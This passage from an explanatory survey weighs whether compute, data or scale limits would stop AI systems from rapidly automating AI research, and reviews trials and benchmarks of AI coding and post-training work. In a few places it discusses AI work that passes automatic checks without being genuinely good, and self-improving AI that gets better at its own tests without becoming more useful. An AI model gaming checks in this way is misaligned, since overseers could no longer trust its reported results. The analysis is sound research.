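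Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments at close to full size. Forethought's Davidson also argues that if these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

A reader of the note objected that this may be true of the world as a whole but not of any leading company. A company that raises its spending on a final training run from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of that run, for another $50 million. Leading companies may have kept running as many large experiments as before, and if so, the record doesn't rule out that such experiments are essential. Davidson replied, without much confidence, that companies had probably increased the size of their largest runs faster than their total compute.

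Another reader argued from history that raw compute is not the bottleneck. The compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since 2012, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, the shortage of people should by now have made extra chips nearly worthless, and companies should be spending a falling share of their budgets on them. Instead, that share has risen. Davidson found this argument persuasive, but noted that it is much weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way.

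The same reader proposed a thought experiment about a company that has all of OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's average one. This company would presumably make much slower progress than OpenAI. It would then be a strange coincidence if better and faster thinking stopped helping just above the level of today's human researchers. One could reply that the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas researchers at real companies keep asking for more. Davidson still thought the example was probably the best argument against large experiments being a bottleneck.

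Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the figures from manufacturing. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a workforce thousands of times larger extrapolates far beyond the data. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

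Studies covering longer periods tend to find values of σ closer to 1. Jones suggests this is because firms take time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson expects AI researchers who think very quickly to reorganise their work within days or weeks. But they would have to test the new methods, which could require experiments on the same limited chips.

Finally, Davidson thinks the ceilings that follow from the economic estimates are too low to be believable, because abundant AI labour could improve every part of the training process, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Based on conversations with AI researchers, he considers a maximum speed below ten times today's implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This is the least secure part of the argument, because the maximum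 speed and σ are almost the same quantity, so a judgement about one is not independent evidence about the other.

Davidson says that values within this range make little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. The table suggests they matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, research would be 10 times faster at one end of the range and 32 times faster at the other. Both would still be very large accelerations, and in both cases the bottleneck would mostly limit research after labour had grown further.

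Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. It defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year, without additional hardware. A company could fall well short of this threshold and still make several years' progress in one year.

### Improvements that depend on scale

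Estimates of r and the debate about experiments both rely on measurements of how fast algorithms have improved. The best-known measurements come from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared the performance of 230 historical models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using a single figure like this means assuming that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

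Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components saved less than half of the compute. Together, the tested improvements, including the transformer itself, made the model 7.9 times more efficient than a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the main type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the individual gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

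Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments did not cover, such as better data and better ways of splitting up text, raises the total to about 76. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger.

The explanation appears to be scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and measured how far their error was above the lowest level any model could reach. With ten times the compute, this excess error falls by about 19% for a transformer but only about 14% for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

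They then extended these curves to the amount of compute that a typical notable model used in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A 2022 discovery about how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text accounts for another factor of 3.7, and it also matters more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of algorithmic gains.

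The total is very uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers roughly a 100,000-fold increase in compute. A 25% change in the gap between the two curves moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and about 36,000. Throughout that range, though, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

This matters for self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips because part of the measured progress required no new discoveries. After the transformer appeared, companies kept increasing their efficiency advantage over the LSTM by training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that use the same algorithms. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A company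 that stopped adding chips would get no more progress of this kind, however many AI researchers it had. It would also find it harder to recognise another advance like the transformer, because the advantage might not show in small tests.

The values of r would then be too high for such a company. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from this line of research that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Their own calculation uses a threefold improvement. If research effort triples every year, r falls from 1 to about 0.8 at the frontier rate and 0.4 at the small-scale rate. At the lower value, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by about 42% to sustain an acceleration, compared with 15% when r is 1.

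This does not prove that self-improvement would stall. A frontier company already has enough chips to gain a lot immediately from a new design as good as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also studied pretraining only up to 2023, left out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, and relied on rough estimates for data. Magic's more recent method, which matched a leading open model with a fiftieth of the compute, suggests that large savings are still possible without a larger training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support a plausible argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

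### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that statistical work on existing records has yielded most of what it can, and that experiments would now be more useful. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. In Whitfill and Wu's data, companies chose their own budgets, so a company might have bought more chips per researcher because its researchers had become better at using them. Random budgets would rule out that explanation. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of this kind, and Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to run them.

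The trials would need to vary labour by a large factor. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the number of researchers increases research effort by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if σ is 0.71. No realistic trial could distinguish these two results, yet adding researchers alone could speed up progress without limit if σ is 1, and never more than sixfold if σ is 0.71. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort would increase 32-fold if σ is 1 and fivefold if σ is 0.71. A company could not hire people on that scale for an experiment, but it could run a similar trial with AI agents if it separated the effect of limited compute from the tendency of agents to duplicate each other's work.

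A second set of experiments would test how well small training runs predict large ones. Researchers could develop improvements on a small budget, then measure how much compute each one saves at several larger scales. If the savings persisted at those scales, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and the first of Whitfill and Wu's models would be closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill also want controlled tests of how much past progress came from better data. The main difficulty is cost, because checking whether an improvement works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

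## Whether training data would run short

Much of the progress that these estimates attribute to algorithms may have come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small language models with combinations of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient.

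Most of the datasets were different selections from one archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Developers can improve their selection from a fixed archive only so far, so a self-improving system would eventually need data from somewhere else. But the ratio may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little room for useless text and benefit most from careful filtering, and Patel and Han tested theirs mainly on easy multiple-choice questions.

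### What kind of data, and when

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) distinguishes three shortages a developer might face, in the quantity, quality and coverage of its data. More quantity means more data of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopaedia articles. Higher quality means data that teach the same skills to a higher standard, such as an expert's worked solution instead of a student's. Broader coverage means data on skills missing from the dataset, such as operating a machine in a factory. A company can have millions of finished financial spreadsheets but almost no record of how an analyst builds one.

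The effect of a data shortage depends on when it occurs. Before AI can match people at AI research, a shortage would postpone a software intelligence explosion. During the explosion, it might stop progress from accelerating. Afterwards, when companies try to deploy AI across the economy, a shortage could leave them with systems that are superhuman at AI research but cannot do most other jobs.

### The supply of internet text

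The best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), estimated that the web pages a search engine can find held about 510 trillion tokens of text, though the true figure could be four times lower or higher. It estimated that developers could use 10–40% of this text without losing quality, and that training on it repeatedly could be as useful as having up to five times as much new text. These adjustments left the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens.

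The largest training datasets at the time contained about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate at which they would pass 300 trillion tokens in about four years. The stock of text was growing by at most 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues therefore gave 2028 as the median date for using up the stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Developers will run out of text sooner if they "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient, so that the finished model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that overtraining by a factor of 100 would bring the date forward to 2025. Patel and Han say that frontier models are now overtrained by up to that factor, so some developers may already have used most of the good text. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the leading companies rarely publish the size of their datasets.

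An earlier version of the forecast was less accurate. In 2022, Epoch AI expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Developers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than hand-picked collections, so there was much more good text than it had seemed.

Running low on text has not stopped AI progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's base models got little better at predicting text between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Almost all of the company's progress came from post-training and reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

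Pretraining then sped up as well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that this loss used to fall by about 0.022 a year and now falls by about 0.156, a sevenfold acceleration. This means the probability of the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported in December that the loss of Anthropic's models has been falling too.

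This does not show that developers have found an unlimited substitute for human text. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the recent pace may not last. OpenAI also measured loss on its own code, and code is the kind of text that AI can most easily produce and check. The forecast of when human text would run out could still be right, since Villalobos and colleagues never predicted that progress would then end. They thought synthetic data, more efficient learning and data from other fields might keep it going.

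### The case that data will be the limit

Today's sceptics worry more about what the training data covers than about how much text there is. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. The internet is full of descriptions of work and advice about it, but has few records of people doing it. Programming is an exception because the code online is the work itself. For most other jobs, Reed says, training on internet text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

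The usual answer is that AI will become more sample-efficient, needing less data to learn a new skill. Reed replies that a system that learned a thousand times more from each example would still need examples to learn from. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other kinds of work lack a comparable supply of examples.

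Reed also doubts that AI could simulate the missing practice. It would have to judge its own success at tasks it did not yet understand, and automatic judges make mistakes even in programming. On SWE-bench, a software benchmark, project maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Simulation also can't supply information that doesn't exist yet, such as what customers will pay for a new product, which a company learns by selling it. Reed concludes that an AI system improving itself in isolation would get better at its own tests without becoming much more useful in the real world.

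Reed's essay is about superintelligence in every field, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, applies the argument to AI research too. Research involves designing experiments, running huge computer clusters and coordinating many projects, and much of the knowledge needed is in people's heads. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt to use them would fail. He expects many such small delays to add several years to a takeoff.

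Experts are scarce as well. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for frontier AI companies. Some of these environments teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and the company needs specialists in such attacks to design the tasks. McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". Expert demonstrations are also limited by the quality of the experts' work, because a model that only imitates experts has nothing better to imitate.

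AI could in principle generate the missing data itself, but sceptics argue that current models don't understand messy real-world work well enough to simulate it, and won't until they have data from it. Self-driving cars took decades for a related reason: safety limits how quickly a car can practise on real roads.

Transformer reports that AI companies now pay billions of dollars a year for outside data to overcome these problems and that, by some guesses, they use about 20% of their compute to generate their own. The optimists and sceptics in its article disagree mainly about timing. The optimists expect AI to start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics think it might take five years, 20 years or longer.

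The sceptics' argument is strongest for jobs outside AI companies and weakest for AI research. Much of that research consists of code and experiments with numerical results, and it happens inside the companies that need the data. Forethought points out that when AI does badly at a research task, its developers can study the failure closely and design a solution for it. They cannot do that for work at a hospital or law firm without access to it.

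### Data from automatic checking

Reinforcement learning with automatic checking produces data that nobody had recorded before. A developer gives a model a problem and uses a program to check its answers. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts and three pass. Training then makes the steps in those three more likely, and the developer can also save the successful attempts as worked examples for later models. As the model improves, it moves on to harder problems.

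Because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, this method can train a model to surpass the best human work. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. But each attempt yields little information. Forethought notes that a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a reward, and suggests that rewarding the intermediate steps could provide a large, one-time increase in data.

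The method has worked very well in mathematics. In July, Transformer quoted Dwarkesh Patel as suspecting that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. By November he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive, partly because an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research suits this kind of system even better than mathematics does. An AI company mostly wants to know which training method works, which it can test, whereas mathematicians want new concepts and understanding.

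It is less clear how far the skill transfers to work that is hard to check. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. WeirdML problems are easy to check, so if this explanation is right, the skill can transfer poorly even between two kinds of work that are easy to check.

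Other evidence on how widely reinforcement learning transfers is mixed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do his video editor's job. He adds that it is still far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and that people now use reasoning models in many fields, although developers first worked on them with school mathematics and simple code. That suggests some transfer, although larger models and better pretraining also contributed. But Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which describes engineers each spending a week fixing one failure in a frontier model. If reinforcement learning transferred widely, developers would have less need for such work.

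Patel responds by proposing better tests. He suggests measuring how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These test the ability to learn, which matters in every field. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of making general AI is finding measures that a system cannot satisfy by cheating. Patel's tests are hard to cheat on, but no one has yet shown that a company could use them to choose between thousands of small changes.

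Forethought agrees with the sceptics about much of this first stage. AI developers have plenty of code but few records of good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly from one task to another, developers may have to create training data for most of the varied tasks in AI research, which could significantly delay its automation.

### Data during a software intelligence explosion

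Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to be a serious problem once AI can do the research. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate improvements in efficiency, and a more efficient method reaches the same ability with less computation and less data. Researchers can use the same data in every experiment. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not process ever larger datasets anyway.

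But if much of the past gain in efficiency came from better data, the forecasts still assume that data will keep improving. AI could make some of those improvements. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many past improvements to datasets were the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. However, better selection can't provide work of a higher standard than the best in the archive.

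Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the standard of the best available human work. Below that ceiling, developers improve their data by collecting knowledge that people already have. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Above the ceiling, nobody has the knowledge, so AI must create better examples than any it has seen.

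One way is to let a model think about a problem for much longer than usual, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. The process can then be repeated with the new model on harder problems. People and AI systems can also set problems that they cannot solve but whose answers they can check. Forethought expects both methods to work but to take more effort and scarce compute than copying experts. It adds that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect may be small.

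Training data would not cover newly invented techniques. Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it or using it. If AI invented a replacement, there would be no such literature. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". An AI system might match human researchers on methods it learned from people but fall behind them on methods it invents.

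AI could teach the next model about each invention by describing it in the training data. It would have to write a large and varied literature on each one, not just a few papers, because today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever takes in. Models also often learn less from purely synthetic data than from a mixture that includes human writing. Companies could reduce the amount of writing needed by making training more sample-efficient or by improving models' ability to learn from material they are given while working, but either would take time away from other research.

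### Whether the cost must stay the same

Forethought mainly argues that these problems would slow every step of an explosion, but each step would still be shorter than the last. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made both steps 50% longer, they would take six months and six weeks, and progress would still accelerate. Forethought thinks the lack of better human examples adds about the same difficulty to both steps.

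This argument works even if the cost is not exactly equal, as long as it does not grow too fast. The table adds a third step to the example, again a quarter as long as the one before, and shows how many months each step takes under different assumptions.

| Effect of data problems | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
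| Delay factor starts at 1.5 and doubles each step | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Delay factor starts at 1.5 and quadruples each step | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Every step takes two extra months | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |

Progress accelerates even if the delay factor doubles at every step, because without data problems each step would take a quarter as long as the last. Acceleration ends only if the factor quadruples each time. If the underlying acceleration is weaker, much slower growth in the delay factor is enough to end it. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, so a delay factor that grew by about a third with each doubling would cancel the acceleration.

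In the last row, the delay is a fixed time, so no step can take less than two months. Ord's minimum generation time sets a similar limit. As AI improves, it should take less time to produce data by thinking, which fits Forethought's assumption of a constant percentage. Data that must come from people, customers or laboratories may take nearly as long to collect at every step, in which case progress settles at a steady pace.

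Nobody has measured how the paradigm tax changes from one step to the next. It could rise, because each invention would take AI further from what people have written about, and errors in one model's teaching material could pass to the next. It could also fall, and Forethought says it will disappear once AI can learn a new technique from a few examples. Forethought thinks an abrupt change at the human ceiling is more likely than a gradual one, in which data quality gets harder to raise as it approaches the ceiling. If the change is gradual, past progress already includes the slowdown, and AI might accelerate more than expected after passing the ceiling.

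A reader of the essay raised a more serious difficulty. Good researchers continually revise their sense of which ideas are promising, using only a few results. The reader suspected that a meaningful explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI had roughly human sample efficiency, because its judgement would otherwise become outdated as the field moved. If that is right, the first step might never finish, and the relative demands of later steps would not matter. Forethought would answer that AI can make up for weak judgement with speed, numbers and constant testing. It says it would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

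### Learning the rest of the economy's jobs

An AI system that emerged from an intelligence explosion would know little about the details of most jobs. Forethought expects it to learn them quickly because learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Developers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved long before abstract mathematics existed, yet people can learn mathematics.

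Forethought proposes that companies develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and a few real jobs, and keep revising it until it works on all of them. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre would have varied enough problems to tell a good method from a bad one. The dispute is partly empirical, and a company could learn a lot by testing whether methods developed on mathematics and code also help a system learn, for instance, specialised accounting software. Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far.

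To estimate how long it would take to collect data on a job, Forethought imagines 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months. Together they would record about 330 years of work, or eleven 30-year careers. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would have more than enough data to learn the job.

For a less efficient system, 330 years of experience might be far too little. If AI needed 100,000 times as much experience as a person, it would learn less from those 330 years than a person learns in one working day. A trained model already knows a great deal and does not learn each job from nothing, so this comparison is too pessimistic, but the estimate still depends heavily on better sample efficiency.

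Recording more people would not solve every problem. A thousand four-month recordings would contain many short tasks but no five-year project, and they could not show whether a decision made in the first week turned out well in the third year. Forethought also accepts that some skills are specific to a single role in a single organisation. AI would have to learn these by shadowing the person who does the job.

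### Whether firms would share their data

AI companies would also need employers' permission for the recordings. Many firms depend on knowledge that their rivals lack, and a firm that gave it to an AI company might soon see competitors using it. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Forethought gives two reasons to expect deals anyway. Data that helped to automate a whole industry could be worth more than all the profits the data's owner expected to make, so an AI company could afford a very high price. Or the AI company could train a separate model that only the data's owner may use. This would protect the owner's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if it could combine data from many firms.

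Even a deal that would benefit everyone might fail. Forethought gives the example of three firms that each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm takes $4 because it controls the one thing that AI cannot replace. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, down from $2, so no two firms want to sell without the third. When all three sell, at least one must receive $3 or less, and it could get $4 by holding out. All three would gain by agreeing to sell and split the $9 equally, but such an agreement would be hard to reach and to keep.

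Employees may also refuse to record their work to train the AI that will replace them, and privacy law could delay the use of customer data in heavily regulated industries. Forethought thinks competition will overcome most of this resistance, because firms that refuse AI will struggle once a rival has adopted it. It guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. This estimate excludes hospitals, governments and other organisations that face little competition.

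Reed concludes instead that owners of data have much more bargaining power than they realise. He says Ukraine is already using this power, and thinks Europe's long record in science and industry could give it a similar advantage. If the owners ask too much, AI companies might start their own businesses in an industry to collect the data themselves. Reed finds this plausible, but it would take a lot of time and money.

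## Trials and benchmarks of AI doing research work

If AI lacks practice at messy work, as Reed argues, its test scores should overstate how useful it is in real projects. Researchers have looked for this gap by timing people who work with and without AI, asking experts to judge what AI produces, and giving AI agents small research projects to do alone. Most of these studies find a gap, but AI has improved so quickly that some of the best-known results describe obsolete tools.

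### Developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR found that the developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, believing it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time. The slowdown surprised METR because the best models of the period could already solve 40–52% of the issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark without help.

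In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second trial with newer tools, involving ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals run from a clear saving to a 9% slowdown, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

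A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where it saves the most time. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and two that take 20 hours each. AI saves 10% of the time on the short tasks and 90% on the long ones, which cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the short tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10% instead of 50%.

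METR had also cut the pay for the second trial from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off taking part. Developers found it hard to say how long a task took when they did something else while an agent worked on it.

Randomised trials are still the best way to test whether AI makes ordinary tasks quicker, but they get harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR could randomly assign AI to developers instead of to tasks. Developers could then no longer keep particular tasks out of the trial, but the keenest users of AI would be even less likely to sign up. Either design would provide little evidence about a whole research programme, because the participants maintain existing software and do not have to decide which research is worth doing.

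### Speed and value

A person can finish tasks much faster without getting much more useful work done, so METR asked about both speed and value when it surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

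One of METR's examples is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Suppose this takes one hour instead of 20, and the researcher spends the other 39 hours of the week working as before. The same output would have taken 59 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report working almost 1.5 times as fast. But if the dashboard is a convenience nobody would have built by hand, it has hardly advanced the project.

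Value is the more relevant measure for recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues based their 9% estimate for Anthropic on a fourfold gain that engineers reported, but METR suspects that people answering such surveys are thinking of speed rather than value. If the real gain were only twofold, the estimate would fall to about 4%.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial showed how badly people can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's own staff, who know about that finding, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public output of two of them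 and concluded that both had overstated the change.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical either. But surveys are cheap and can cover work that is hard to study in a trial. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, because managers may judge this better than the people doing the work.

### Code that passes its tests

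Most programming benchmarks judge an AI system's success with automatic tests, which show whether the code behaves correctly in the cases they cover. People who maintain a project also care whether others can understand the code and change it safely.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes to three open-source projects. Nearly all had passed the SWE-bench tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of those, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

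METR measured this inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which changes were human-written, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore counted 68% as a full score, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On this scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests.

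Some changes were rejected for poor style, others because they broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem. Newer models tended to make less serious mistakes. Claude Opus 4's changes were approved hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected changes worked and were only badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

It is unclear whether the gap was growing. Scores on the automatic tests rose about ten points a year faster than scores from the maintainers, but the difference is barely distinguishable from noise when METR includes only the leading models of each period. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

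Each model in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. METR therefore does not conclude that AI was unable to write acceptable code, and many of the rejected changes might have needed only a second attempt. The study is better evidence that someone still had to review and correct AI's work, which takes time even when the corrections are easy.

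Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a real project's tests often check for one particular solution, so they may reject another that works just as well. METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it checked. A more serious problem is that benchmark tasks can end up in a model's training data. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching to another benchmark for this reason.

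### Judging code as a maintainer would

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Besides running ordinary tests, FrontierCode checks whether an agent changed only what it needed to and whether the code follows the project's conventions. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the original code, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem the agent was asked to fix.

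Maintainers mark some requirements as essential, and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of multi-line warnings but printed the remaining lines directly. If someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, each multi-line warning would be split between two places. A test of the program's current output would not reveal this fault, because that output was correct.

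In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more essential requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November. Leading models are therefore improving fairly quickly at work that simple tests don't measure.

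The new version also separates models that had scored similarly. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was ten points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and is 28 points behind on version 2.0. This is probably partly because FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, when an instruction mentions a bug in one part of the program, the agent might also need to find the same bug in a similar part.

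Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a much faster version of a software library. The instructions list which features to include and which to ignore, describe the hidden tests, and give the exact speed required. A model can excel at such tasks and still need a person to work out what to ask for.

FrontierCode gives an agent that misses one essential requirement the same zero as one that achieves nothing, even though a single comment from a reviewer might have been enough to fix the first agent's work. As with METR's study, a score of 49% is therefore a better measure of how often a company could accept the work without checking it than of how much of the work AI can do.

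### Agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can improve a small language model by post-training it, which is a more complete research task than maintaining software. Each agent gets a model with up to 4 billion parameters, a test on which to improve it, one powerful chip and ten hours. It gets no training data or starter code, and has to find data, choose a method, run experiments and hand in a finished model. Pairing four models with seven tests gives 28 such tasks.

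In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Much of the early gain was fairly easy to get, because untrained models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. Showing them a few examples raises their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions, but thought getting near the developers' scores would be much harder.

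Scores have since passed 30%. The table compares two results from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) with those of the untrained models and the developers' own versions. One is for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the company's standard coding software. The other is for TrainExplorer, a system of several cooperating agents that all use the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

| Test | Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' version |
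|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Short programs | 12.8 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

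TrainExplorer closed 72% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions, compared with 36% for the best agent in March. The comparison does not include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents may do better.

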